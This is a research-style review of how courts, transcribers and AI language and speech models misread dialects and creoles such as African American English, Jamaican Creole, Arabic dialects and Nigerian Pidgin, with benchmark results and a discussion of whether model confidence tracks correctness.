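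Some court reporters do ask for clarification. Rachel Jeantel, a friend of Trayvon Martin, testified in African American English at the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman, who had shot Martin. When she said "second later", without the plural *-s*, the court reporter interrupted with "Second later?" Jeantel replied "A couple second later", which made clear that she meant more than one.

Transcription conventions can also hide errors. Alger (2021) explains in *More Than What Meets the Ear* that readers of transcripts expect reporters to "clean up" speech that sounds ungrammatical. A reporter who takes a dialect form for a mistake may correct it in good faith and change the meaning. Judges and lawyers usually deal with obvious slips, such as words attributed to the wrong speaker, but they have no reason to check a fluent rewording.

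Rickford and King compared a police transcript of a 2015 jail call in California with the recording and found errors both with and without a sign of doubt. The transcriber typed question marks in place of "He come tell me bout", which introduces a quotation and expresses indignation. But "I'm fitna be admitted", meaning that the speaker is about to be admitted, became "I'm fit to be admitted" with no sign of doubt, so anyone relying on the question marks to find errors would have missed it.

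A misunderstanding can make a definite statement sound uncertain. In a case from central Australia, a witness who spoke Aboriginal English called a man named Charcoal Jack "properly his father". *Properly* here means "real", and it distinguishes a biological father from his brothers, whom speakers may also call "father". The official transcript read "probably his father".

Judges have also found ambiguity where speakers of the dialect would hear none. In a 2007 federal appeal, a dissenting judge listened to an emergency call and argued that "he finna shoot me" could refer to the present or the past. The judge had consulted Urban Dictionary, a website where users write the definitions. In African American English, speakers can drop *is* but not *was*, so the sentence can only mean that he is about to shoot. The judge was right to see a difficulty, but it came from not knowing the dialect's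 grammar.

Ten years later, the Louisiana Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal of a man who, according to the transcript, had told police, "Why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". One justice called the request ambiguous, although *dog*, or *dawg*, is a way of addressing someone. The police could have settled the matter by asking whether he wanted a lawyer.

### Jamaican Creole in interviews and on tape

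Creole speakers face similar problems, sometimes before a case reaches court. Brown-Blake and Chambers (2008), in *The Jamaican Creole speaker in the UK justice system*, examined interviews that police, customs officers and lawyers in the UK held with suspects and possible witnesses who spoke mainly or only Jamaican Creole. The study found misunderstandings between participants during the interviews, and additional ones in the transcripts.

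In the transcript of one of these police interviews, "mi drap a groun" ("I fell to the ground") became "I drop the gun". Falling to the ground was a natural response to hearing shots, but the transcript implies that the speaker was holding a gun when the shooting started, and the next words, "and then I run", make it sound like the speaker was escaping. The interpreter Chambers caught the error, and it had no legal consequences.

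The creole speaker can also misunderstand. In varieties between the deepest creole and standard English, the sound *a* means "I". Brown-Blake (2023), in *Giving expert evidence in connection with Caribbean English vernacular languages*, explains that speakers may therefore hear an uncommon English word such as *account* as "I count". An officer who asked about an account and got an answer about counting might well think the suspect was being evasive.

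Brown-Blake and Chambers recommend using interpreters throughout such interviews and during transcription. Chambers told Rickford and King that, in practice, a court may bring in an interpreter only partway through a trial, once the lawyers find they cannot agree on the facts.

Even experts can disagree about a creole recording. *Competing creole transcripts on trial* (Patrick and Buell, 2000) describes a 1998 trial in Brooklyn in which the prosecution relied on secretly recorded conversations between Jamaican gang members. In one of them, an informant asked a defendant, Donald George Brown, about a fatal shooting at a dance. The prosecution's translator, a native speaker of Jamaican Creole, translated part of the reply as "It's Scarry's gun I used too, you know", referring to another gang member. A linguist hired by the defence translated it as "Scarry's gun, I am used to, you know". In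 the first translation Brown was confessing to firing the gun, while in the second he was saying only that he knew it well.

The two versions differ mainly in one consonant, because *used* has a *z* sound when it means "employed" and an *s* sound in "used to". The defence linguist studied creoles but did not claim to be a native speaker of any, or to have special knowledge of Jamaican. Patrick, who grew up in Jamaica and testified for the prosecution, listened to the line at least a hundred times and always heard a *z*. He suspected that the defence linguist had filled a gap with American English, since Jamaicans rarely if ever say "used to" to mean "accustomed to".

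Patrick also told the jury that speakers often pronounce a final *z* as *s*, so even a clear *s* would have fitted both meanings. If so, the defence linguist had no grounds for certainty about the meaning, even if he had heard the sound correctly. The rest of the conversation supported the prosecution's reading more strongly. Brown then said that in such situations he does not leave until the breath has left the body, which would make little sense as an explanation that he recognised a gun.

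The jury, which did not speak the language, also heard ballistic evidence and testimony from an accomplice. It convicted Brown of six murders, including this one. The published account comes from the prosecution's side, because Buell was the prosecutor who hired Patrick, but the defence lawyers later asked for a new trial, partly because they said their own expert had misled them.

### The dispute over Kwame Richardson's English

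In *United States v. Kwame Richardson*, the court had to decide how much English a speaker of Guyanese Creole understood. Richardson, who faced drug charges in New York, answered questions after an officer told him his rights in English without an interpreter. In the United States, a waiver of these rights, which include the right to a lawyer, is valid only if the suspect understands them. Richardson's lawyers argued that he had not understood them and asked the court to exclude his answers.

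The judge refused in 2010, finding that Richardson's English was strong enough, partly because an agent testified that the two had spoken English during the interview. Brown-Blake objects that the agent's questions were simple, such as whether Richardson had come alone and whether he knew what drug was in the suitcase. Someone can answer these and still not follow a legal warning. One form described Richardson as fluent in English as a second language, but a bail report gave his main language as "Creole/English" and said that he needed an interpreter.

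Hubert Devonish, a linguist at the University of the West Indies, tested Richardson's English for the defence in a telephone interview of about half an hour. Devonish read out a text structured like the warning, in which a financial adviser "will be assigned to you". Richardson asked what "assign" meant and whether he had to sign something. Devonish took this as evidence of a misunderstanding, but Richardson had also noticed the unfamiliar word and asked for clarification by checking a guess about it. If the officer had asked Richardson to explain the warning in his own words, a similar difficulty might have emerged before the questioning began.

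The defence never used Devonish's report. The prosecutors had planned to argue that Richardson could have faked poor English and that a court did not need an expert to judge the matter. Nobody established whether he had understood the warning, so the case is not a proven misunderstanding, but it illustrates how fluent answers can pass for comprehension. A Bronx judge had been more cautious in a 2003 case that Rickford and King describe. A defence lawyer objected to an interpreter for Krio, the English-based creole of Sierra Leone, calling it "English with a bad accent". The judge ruled that Krio is a separate language that people cannot readily understand without an interpreter.

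### The "good morning" arrest

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with a morning greeting in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Magid (2017) reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and realised their mistake only while questioning him. They released him after several hours.

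The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) notes that the police confirmed the mistaken arrest but would neither confirm nor deny the details in Haaretz. The bulldozer in the photograph seems to have given the officers less reason to doubt the translation, because attackers had used bulldozers before.

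Facebook apologised but did not explain the cause. An engineering manager told Gizmodo only that the system had made an error and that the company had taken steps to address it (*Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*).

Commenters on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, tried to work out what had happened. Several identified the Arabic word as *yusabbihhum*, apparently short for a colloquial phrase meaning "may God make them spend the morning well". Changing one letter gives a word for "slaughter them", and leaving one out gives a word that can mean "hurt them". Another commenter found a rare dictionary sense of the original verb, "to attack in the morning".

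Dialect may have contributed. One commenter suspected that the word was more common in everyday speech than in formal Arabic and so might have been missing from Facebook's training text. But a system can also misread a letter in standard Arabic, and Facebook has not confirmed any of these explanations, so this is not a documented case of a failure caused by dialect. The same commenter noted that the translation came with a link for rating it, but the link would have been little use to an officer who could not read the original.

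## How well models understand dialect and creole input

Researchers estimate how often models misunderstand a dialect or creole by giving a model the same questions in a standard variety and in a dialect, then comparing the scores. Both versions require the same knowledge, so most of the difference should come from the language. The difference is often only a few points on written exam questions, but models fail almost completely on isolated dialect words and some kinds of speech. A few of the largest differences, though, seem to come from the way a test collects answers.

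### Exam questions in Arabic dialects

Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025), in *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, tested 19 open models on 3,135 multiple-choice questions in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Emirati and Moroccan Arabic, as well as Standard Arabic and English. The questions came from an English test and covered 32 subjects, including law, nutrition and astronomy. Native or near-native speakers translated them into each dialect by hand, and other native speakers reviewed the translations. The models dated from 2023 to 2025 and were fairly small, with 1 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

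On average, the models answered 62.8% of the questions correctly in English, 51.9% in Standard Arabic and 47.7% in the dialects. The dialect averages ranged from 45.0% for Moroccan to 49.8% for Emirati. Every model did worse in the dialects than in Standard Arabic, by 1.1 to 5.3 points.

An average loss of 4.2 points sounds small, but each question has four options, so a model that understands nothing still gets about 25%. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its accuracy is

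k + (1 − k)/4

which gives k = 35.9% for Standard Arabic and 30.3% for the dialects. On this rough calculation, switching to a dialect cost the models about one in six of the answers they knew in Standard Arabic. Jais-2-70B, a much larger model that the researchers added later, fell from 70.7% to 67.2%, or about one in thirteen of the answers it knew. It lost almost as many points as the small models but a much smaller share of its knowledge.

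A model that scores poorly in a dialect may be weak in the whole language. Qwen3-4B scored 27.6% in the dialects, barely better than guessing. When the researchers used Google's translation software to put the dialect questions into English, its accuracy rose to 55.0%, so many of its errors came from failing to understand the questions. But it also scored only 31.2% in Standard Arabic, which suggests that it was weak in Arabic generally. Across all 19 models, translation into English added 5.6 points, much of it from Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, while naming the dialect in the prompt lowered scores slightly.

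These questions probably understate the difficulty of everyday dialect. Exam questions contain many technical terms, and translators were instructed to keep the Standard Arabic word where it sounded natural. The vocabulary overlap with Standard Arabic was 0.70 for the Saudi questions and 0.41 for the Moroccan ones, on the same measure that Adelani and colleagues used for Nigerian Pidgin. An everyday message from Casablanca, such as a complaint about a late delivery, might well overlap less.

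### English varieties and the answer format

*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 12 tasks, comparing standard American English with African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and colloquial Singaporean English. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B.

In this test, a language model (GPT-4o) also wrote the dialect text, rewriting each question after seeing three example sentences in the dialect. The researchers discarded rewrites that stayed too close to the original. Native speakers rated a random sample of 120 rewrites above 6 out of 7 on average for faithfulness and fluency, but they did not check the rest.

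Some rewrites changed more than the dialect. In a maths problem rewritten into Indian English, a soda at $0.25 an ounce became a cold drink at 25 paise an ounce. The Jamaican examples given to GPT-4o were in standard newspaper English, but it produced sentences beginning "All di people dem weh live inna Lawton Park", which is much closer to Jamaican Creole. The scores for "Jamaican English" therefore reflect GPT-4o's imitation of Jamaican writing, which may differ from what Jamaican users type.

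The largest gap is in grade-school maths problems, where GPT-4o mini solved 88.9% in standard English and only 35.5% in African American English. The gap disappeared when the prompt included an instruction to work step by step. The table gives accuracy in percent for both dialects, with and without that instruction.

| Model and task | Dialect, no instruction | Standard, no instruction | Dialect, step by step | Standard, step by step |
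|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, maths | 35.5 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o, maths | 57.3 | 89.3 | 85.6 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, maths | 74.5 | 89.5 | 66.3 | 90.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 56.3 | 58.4 | 75.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, pronouns | 54.3 | 79.7 | 53.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o, short passages | 89.1 | 91.1 | 88.3 | 91.8 |

The maths problems were worded the same with and without the instruction, so a model that misread them should have kept failing when the instruction was added. GPT-4o mini did not, so it could evidently understand them. Gupta and colleagues do not investigate why it failed without the instruction, but the shorter prompt may have led it to give only a number for the dialect problems and to write out its working for the standard ones.

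That explanation does not fit every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap widened from 15 points to 24 when it worked step by step, and Llama 3 8B scored 17.5 points higher in African American English than in standard English. Llama is unlikely to understand the dialect that much better, so the test probably ran or graded the two versions differently.

The standard English scores are also suspicious. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 score within about a point of each other on all 12 tasks. In African American English, their scores differ by as much as 20 points on the pronoun task, where the model decides what a pronoun refers to. Such close agreement in standard English would be a remarkable coincidence for three different models, and the paper does not explain it.

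The pronoun task more likely shows a real failure of comprehension. GPT-4o mini answered about 54% of the yes-or-no questions correctly in African American English, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and random guessing would get about half right. Even here, a rewrite that changed the pronoun or the noun could have left a question with no clear answer.

GPT-4o lost only two to four points on yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the instruction made little difference. Given the problems with the rest of the data, that loss is probably a better measure of how well these models read the dialect than the 53-point gap in maths.

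### Dialect words and open requests

Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions let a model score points by guessing. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (Bui, Mager and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 12 open models by having them define words from the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. The words came from a dictionary printed in 1966. Each prompt stated that the word belonged to the Mainz dialect and asked for one definition in Standard German.

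On average, the models correctly defined 4.2% of the 1,851 test words. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 6.3%. Llama also graded all the models' definitions, including its own, and a manual check suggested that its grading was, if anything, slightly lenient. Giving Llama 50 dictionary entries with similar spellings raised its accuracy only to 9.2%, so it probably hadn't learned most of the words.

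The same models defined English words with 86.9% accuracy, but the study has no Standard German baseline, so the difference does not measure the gap between standard and dialect. The test is also harder than conversation, because a dialect dictionary concentrates on words that outsiders do not know, and a sentence would usually give some clue to their meaning. A score of 4.2% therefore does not mean that models misunderstand 96% of what people in Mainz say.

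Some of the words can lead a model to make a confident mistake. *Aaweiderworschd* combines the local forms of the German words for "worker" and "sausage" but means a pickled cucumber, so a model that recognises both parts may well describe a sausage.

Testing models on whole requests is closer to ordinary use. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) sent six models from 2024 and 2025 the same 400 requests in English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yorùbá. A native speaker translated the requests into Pidgin, and a Yorùbá linguist corrected a machine translation into Yorùbá. The study was mainly about safety, so the requests asked for harmful content. But two native speakers per language also judged whether each reply showed that the model had understood the request, and whether it engaged with the request helpfully. The table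 gives the share of replies that passed each test, from a sample of 120 per model and language.

| Model | English, understood | Pidgin, understood | Yorùbá, understood | English, helpful | Pidgin, helpful | Yorùbá, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
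| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Aya 101 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Most of the models understood Pidgin, a creole, far better than Yorùbá, which Anyanwu and colleagues attribute to the vocabulary Pidgin shares with English. Qwen3 32B understood 87% of the Pidgin requests but only 8% of the Yorùbá ones, so an average over "African languages" would misrepresent both. Despite the shared vocabulary, Llama 3.1 8B understood only half of the Pidgin requests, compared with 82% of the English ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well in all three languages, so good performance was possible even for models of that period.

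GPT-4o mini's results suggest that it understands Yorùbá better than English, which is very unlikely. A bare refusal is little evidence that a model understood the input, and the judges may have credited refusals by some models but not others. Small differences in the table therefore deserve little weight.

Helpfulness is an even less direct measure of comprehension, because refusals scored zero. Qwen3 was twice as helpful in Pidgin as in English despite understanding Pidgin less well. The correlation between comprehension and helpfulness was 0.81 in Yorùbá, compared with 0.15 in Pidgin and 0.20 in English. These figures are rough because they cover only six models, but they suggest that poor comprehension was the main obstacle to useful replies in Yorùbá.

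A yes-or-no score for comprehension also treats very different failures as the same. Among the Yorùbá replies that showed no understanding, some from Llama 3.1 8B repeated the request word for word, while some from Aya 101 were stock phrases unrelated to it. Both kinds of reply score zero, as does a fluent answer to a different question.

Users can easily notice when a model repeats their own words, and a simple program could detect this by comparing the reply with the request, but a fluent answer to the wrong question has no such obvious sign of error. The score may also miss smaller errors, because a model could read *don* ("have already") as "don't" and still be counted as understanding the request if its reply is on the right topic.

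### Dialect speech

Models can fail in more ways on speech than on text, because they have to recognise the sounds as well as interpret the words. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 speech models from 2024 and 2025 on quiz questions about Chinese culture. The questions were asked in Mandarin and five regional varieties, without answer options. Speech software produced the dialect recordings. Ten native speakers rated each one, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 7 out of 10 for both wording and pronunciation. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the models.

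| Model | Mandarin | Northeastern | Sichuanese | Henan | Cantonese | Shanghainese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 63.6 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 31.4 | 26.0 |
| StepAudio2-mini | 61.9 | 55.6 | 52.2 | 37.4 | 53.4 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 55.5 | 38.7 | 17.2 | 10.8 | 32.9 | 2.6 |

The number of questions left after screening differs between varieties, so the comparison with Mandarin is not exact, but that alone cannot explain gaps this large. Qwen3-Omni lost about 6 points in Northeastern Mandarin, which is close to the standard, and almost 38 in Shanghainese, which many linguists class as a separate language. StepAudio2-mini, however, did much better in Cantonese than in the Henan dialect, even though the Henan dialect is a form of Mandarin, perhaps because it was trained on more Cantonese.

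Not every wrong answer was a misunderstanding. Li and colleagues report that Kimi-Audio seemed to switch between answering the question and identifying the dialect.

They also tested questions about public services and health insurance, where a wrong answer could do more harm. Qwen3-Omni got 35.7% of these right in Mandarin and 7.9% in Cantonese. The Mandarin score is also poor, so much of the difficulty comes from the subject, but a Cantonese speaker would still get far fewer correct answers.

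More recent speech models still have trouble with dialects. *SEABED* (Rajgarhia, Shaik et al., 2026) tested models with questions about the content of real recordings of regional speech from Thailand. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model tested, answered 69.4% of the questions correctly with answer options and 48.7% without them. GPT-Audio 1.5 scored 47.0% and 21.9%.

The test has no standard Thai version, so it does not measure how much dialect lowers the models' scores. The researchers also chose passages where the dialect made the content especially hard to follow, and one of the three varieties, Pattani Malay, is usually considered a form of Malay rather than Thai. Another Gemini model wrote the questions, so they may have favoured the Gemini models.

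Recent results on written text are better. In *NaijaFacts*, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did about as well in Nigerian languages, including Pidgin, as in English. The scores of the small open models above are therefore a poor guide to how the strongest current models handle a widely spoken creole in writing. Those scores may still help estimate how well models handle a dialect with few written sources, such as that of Mainz, or what businesses can expect if they run small models to save money.

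### How a misheard word becomes clean text

Many voice systems use separate programs to recognise speech and to interpret it. In *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025) studied the recognition step for Jamaican Creole (Patois). They collected more than 40 hours of hand-transcribed Jamaican songs in 30-second clips. Whisper Large, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, had a word error rate of 0.89 on the songs, compared with about 0.05 on standard English.

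The word error rate is usually the number of words that the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. A rate of 0.89 means 89 errors for every 100 words in that transcript. The paper prints a different formula, which can't give a result above 1, but one model started with a rate above 1.1, so the researchers probably used the usual formula.

Backing music and singing also contribute to the gap by making words harder to recognise, and some of the errors may only be differences in spelling, because people spell Patois in various ways. Training a smaller version of Whisper on 40 hours of the songs lowered the error rate to 0.30. That training could have helped with both the music and the language, so the improvement does not show how much each contributed to the gap. Ordinary Jamaican conversation may be much easier for Whisper, but this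 study did not test it.

Madden and colleagues describe an earlier system that transcribed Jamaican songs with a speech recogniser and passed the text to a language model, which looked for lewd lyrics and suggested replacements. A voice assistant built in the same way would work roughly as follows:

1. The recogniser considers several possible words for each stretch of sound. If its training data was mostly standard English, it will tend to favour familiar English words.
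2. It outputs the sequence it rates as most likely and drops the alternatives. A near tie between "ground" and "gun" and an easy choice between them look identical in the transcript.
3. The language model receives the transcript without the recording. If the transcript says "I drop the gun", the model can interpret that sentence perfectly and still be wrong about what the speaker said.

In this case, the language model has little evidence of an error, because nothing is wrong with the sentence it received. The recogniser may have had good evidence of a possible error, but a plain transcript leaves that out. The stress on *BIN* is also lost in transcription.

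Some systems use a language model to correct the transcript before further processing. Madden and colleagues cite research in which this lowered the word error rate. With dialect, it could also hide errors, because a model that turned gibberish into a sensible English sentence would remove the only visible sign of the error.

### Wrong answers with and without doubt

Low accuracy does not show whether a model noticed that it had misunderstood, because most of these tests record only whether the answer was right. In the Arabic test, the researchers calculated the probability the model gave each of the four options and took the highest as its answer. A wrong answer received the same mark whether the model gave it 97% or only 26%, with the rest spread almost evenly. The Mainz prompt asked for a definition of every word, and the researchers marked each definition only as right or wrong, so a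 wrong guess counted the same whether or not the model had any sense that it was guessing.

Suppose two assistants each misread 40 of 100 messages in a dialect. The first asks the speaker what they meant in 35 of those cases, while the second acts on all 40 misreadings. A test that requires an answer to every message would score both assistants at 60%, even though the first leaves 5 misunderstandings unnoticed and the second leaves 40.

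Correct answers can be misleading too. Rajgarhia and colleagues used another language model to check the explanations given with a tenth of the answers across all their tasks, most of which did not test dialect understanding. For 8.7% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's correct answers and 15.0% of GPT-Audio 1.5's, the explanation was unsupported or contradicted by the recording. Some of the tasks also offered the option "cannot be determined from the audio", which was never the right answer, so a model that chose it because it had not understood the recording was always marked wrong.

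## Whether confidence tracks correctness on dialect input

A model that misreads "She BIN married" can still avoid harm if it gives that reading low confidence, because software can then apply a threshold and ask the speaker what she meant. Few researchers have measured confidence on dialect text, and most of those asked models to identify a dialect or its features rather than understand what someone meant. The evidence from under-resourced languages is better. Some models are about as well calibrated in these languages as in a major language, but more wrong answers still pass their confidence thresholds, at least partly because the models make more mistakes.

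### Naming an Arabic dialect

*Evaluating Calibration of Arabic Pre-trained Language Models on Dialectal Text* (Al-Laith and Kebdani, 2025) tested eight models that identify a text's dialect, usually by country. Each model assigns a probability to every label. The label with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

One test set had 15,400 human-labelled texts, 1,100 for each of 14 dialects. Two models had an ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of only 0.02 on it, four ranged from 0.06 to 0.31, and the worst had 0.45. All of them read the same texts, so calibration clearly depends a great deal on the model.

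Calibration was worst for Palestinian and Sudanese Arabic. For Palestinian, the labels may be part of the problem, because Jordanian, Lebanese and Syrian were also options, and a short sentence could easily be normal in all four dialects. A model that confidently labels such a sentence "Jordanian" is marked wrong, even though it hasn't misjudged the text very badly.

The low errors may also overstate how well some models perform. The texts came from a 2023 competition in dialect identification and included its training set, so models built for that series of competitions may have seen them before. One of the two models that scored 0.02 is named after the 2024 competition, but the model named after the 2023 competition had the worst score.

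The second test set is harder to interpret. The researchers ran all eight models on over a million texts and kept the 127,646 on which the models agreed, apparently using the shared answer as the correct label. If so, every answer counts as correct, and ECE is 1 minus the average confidence. The worst model's ECE of 0.44 then means only that its average confidence was 0.56, and doesn't show whether confidence that low was justified.

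A well-calibrated dialect identifier could still be useful, because a system that applies stricter rules to dialect needs the probability that a message is in dialect. But neither test set included Standard Arabic as a label, so the results show how well the models choose between dialects but not how well they distinguish dialect from Standard Arabic.

### Jev and Indian English

Jev is a commercial model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. It takes a passage and a question with fixed answers, such as a list of up to 255 options, and returns a probability for each answer rather than writing text (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*). TypeSafe designed it to give calibrated probabilities but has not published the training method.

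Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, compared Jev with 19 language models on 18 labelling tasks, one of which used Indian English. They preregistered a prediction that Jev would be worse calibrated on that task than on comparable ones, since its training data probably contained little of the dialect. Jev was instead better calibrated on Indian English, with an expected calibration error of 0.063 against a median of 0.157 on seven other single-utterance tasks. When its confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 92% of the time.

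Jev was also the best calibrated model on the Indian English task, and the next best had an ECE of 0.181. That comparison mixes two kinds of confidence, because the 19 language models had to state theirs as a number from 0 to 100. The exact figure is also uncertain, because the task had only 266 sentences, or about 18 for each of the 15 bins used to calculate ECE.

The number of answer options may explain some of the difference between tasks. According to the formula that Deußer and colleagues take from Jev's documentation, its confidence score is

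(Kp − 1)/(K − 1)

where p is the probability of the chosen answer and K the number of options. The score is 0 for a pure guess and 1 for certainty. If p is 0.6, the score is 0.2 with two options but 0.58 with twenty. Even if p matches accuracy perfectly, the score will therefore look badly calibrated when there are few options. Ibrahim and Zaki's summary figures use the score rather than p. The dialect task had a long list of options, while four of the seven comparison tasks had only two or three, so Jev may not have handled Indian English unusually well.

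In the same study, Jev was badly overconfident on a different task, rating empathy in conversations between people supporting each other. It gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9 and got only 38% of those right. Even for the same model, a good match between confidence and correctness on one task is a poor guide to the match on another.

### Recognising a dialect and understanding it

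In the Indian English task, the models had to identify which dialect feature a sentence contained, such as a missing article. A model could do this well and still misunderstand the speaker. It might correctly label "She BIN married" as stressed *BIN* with a confidence of 0.95, then tell the user that the marriage is over. Some of Kuha's students made a similar mistake after a lesson on that feature. Conversely, most speakers of a dialect understand it without being able to name its grammatical features.

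Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (November 2026). Some of their tasks had matching questions in Standard Arabic and in dialects. These tasks tested whether Jev could use the text, not whether it could name the variety. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the newer version, Jev 1.14.0.

| Task | Standard Arabic | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 95.6 | 89.9 |
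| Topic of a sentence | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| Exam questions | 84.8 | 81.1 |
| Purpose of a banking request (Palestinian) | 74.9 | 66.9 |

Jev lost almost nothing on identifying topics, which are fairly easy to guess from a few nouns. It lost the most on banking requests, where it had to work out what the customer wanted, which is also the task closest to what an assistant does. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, lost less on the same requests, falling from 75.9% to 71.5%. The losses also varied between dialects. On the exam questions, from the Arabic test that Altakrori and colleagues built, Jev lost 1.7 points in Saudi Arabic and 7.2 in Moroccan.

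The study reports accuracy but no calibration results, so it does not show whether Jev was less confident on the requests it misread. If Jev's confidence matched its accuracy in Standard Arabic, its average confidence would have to be 8 points lower on the Palestinian requests for it to stay calibrated. If its average confidence did not fall, the ECE would be at least 0.08, and some customers would get the wrong service with no drop in confidence to warn of the errors.

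### Selective prediction in Indonesia

The closest thing to a test of selective prediction on dialects comes from Indonesia. *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on sentences that native speakers had translated from Indonesian into regional languages such as Javanese, Buginese and Minangkabau. Most of these are related to Indonesian but are separate languages, not dialects of it. Jev had to classify sentences as positive or negative in two of the datasets, one of which also included a neutral option, and as one of five emotions in the third.

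The researchers expected Jev to have worse calibration and a larger area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) in the regional languages than in Indonesian. AURC is the average error rate as the system goes from answering only its most confident cases to answering everything. The table shows the change in each measure from Indonesian to the regional languages, and positive numbers mean worse results.

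| Dataset | Change in ECE | Change in AURC |
|---|---|---|
| NusaX, sentiment | −0.036 | +0.058 |
| NusaTranslation, sentiment | −0.020 | +0.039 |
| NusaTranslation, emotion | +0.010 | +0.090 |

Calibration was slightly better in the regional languages on the two sentiment datasets, and the change on the emotion dataset was too small to distinguish from chance. Jev's confidence and accuracy fell by roughly the same amount on regional text. This is encouraging because it means a model's confidence can fall in a language it handles less well.

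AURC was clearly worse on all three datasets. Fadli and colleagues conclude that Jev's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in regional languages, so a confidence threshold removes fewer errors per answer withheld. But AURC also rises when a model makes more errors. If confidence carried no information, AURC would equal the error rate. Even if confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, AURC would be about 0.01 for a model that gets 15% of answers wrong and 0.05 for one that gets 30% wrong. Jev did make more errors in the regional languages. Giving it the Indonesian original never lowered its accuracy, and raised it by 37 points for Buginese.

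The change in AURC therefore doesn't prove that Jev became worse at ranking its answers. The researchers make a similar point when they compare Jev with larger models that have fewer errors to rank. Whatever the cause, if the system answers the same share of messages in Indonesian and in Buginese, Buginese speakers will get more wrong answers.

Low confidence was at least useful for choosing which cases to pass to another model. The researchers sent the 30% of Jev's emotion decisions with the lowest confidence to IndoBERT, a small model trained on labelled examples in each language. Together the two models scored 0.676 on macro-F1, which weights each emotion equally, compared with 0.629 for Jev alone and 0.647 for IndoBERT alone.

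DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about as accurate as Jev but did not lower its confidence as appropriately. It was systematically overconfident, and its ECE was higher than Jev's in every language version. Claude and GPT models stated their confidence as numbers, which ranked their answers well on a sample of the sentiment sentences. Their AURC was between 0.021 and 0.033, compared with 0.066 for Jev, though some of that advantage came from making fewer errors.

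Jev was also right more often on sentences that were more similar to their Indonesian versions, even after the researchers controlled for language. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity multiplied the odds of a correct answer by roughly 1.15 to 1.5, depending on the dataset. This supports judging each message by its distance from the standard variety instead of using one threshold for the whole language. But the researchers measured similarity against each sentence's Indonesian original, which an assistant would not have for a new message.

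These tasks test comprehension only loosely. A model can tell from a single familiar word that a restaurant review is positive and still misunderstand the rest. The sentences were also translations, so they may be closer to Indonesian than what people write on their own.

### Creoles

No published study seems to have tested selective prediction on a creole by itself. The NusaTranslation datasets include Betawi, a language of Jakarta that some linguists class as a Malay-based creole. Indonesian is also a form of Malay, so Betawi is related to Indonesian much as Jamaican Creole is to English. In the sentiment task, Jev's accuracy was only about 2 points higher on the Indonesian originals than on the Betawi sentences, compared with 16 points for Makassarese, a more distant language.

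Betawi was evidently not very hard for Jev, at least in that task. But the calibration and AURC results combine it with six other languages, so they do not show whether Jev was less confident about the Betawi sentences it got wrong. Separate figures for Jamaican Creole and Nigerian Pidgin would be even more useful, because familiar English words often cause the mistakes in those languages.

### English compared with other languages

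*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Ahuja and colleagues that found worse calibration in low-resource languages and in languages unlike English. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues looked for the same gap by giving eight families of open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages. The table compares English with the average of the other 14. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

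| Model | ECE, English | ECE, others | AUROC, English | AUROC, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
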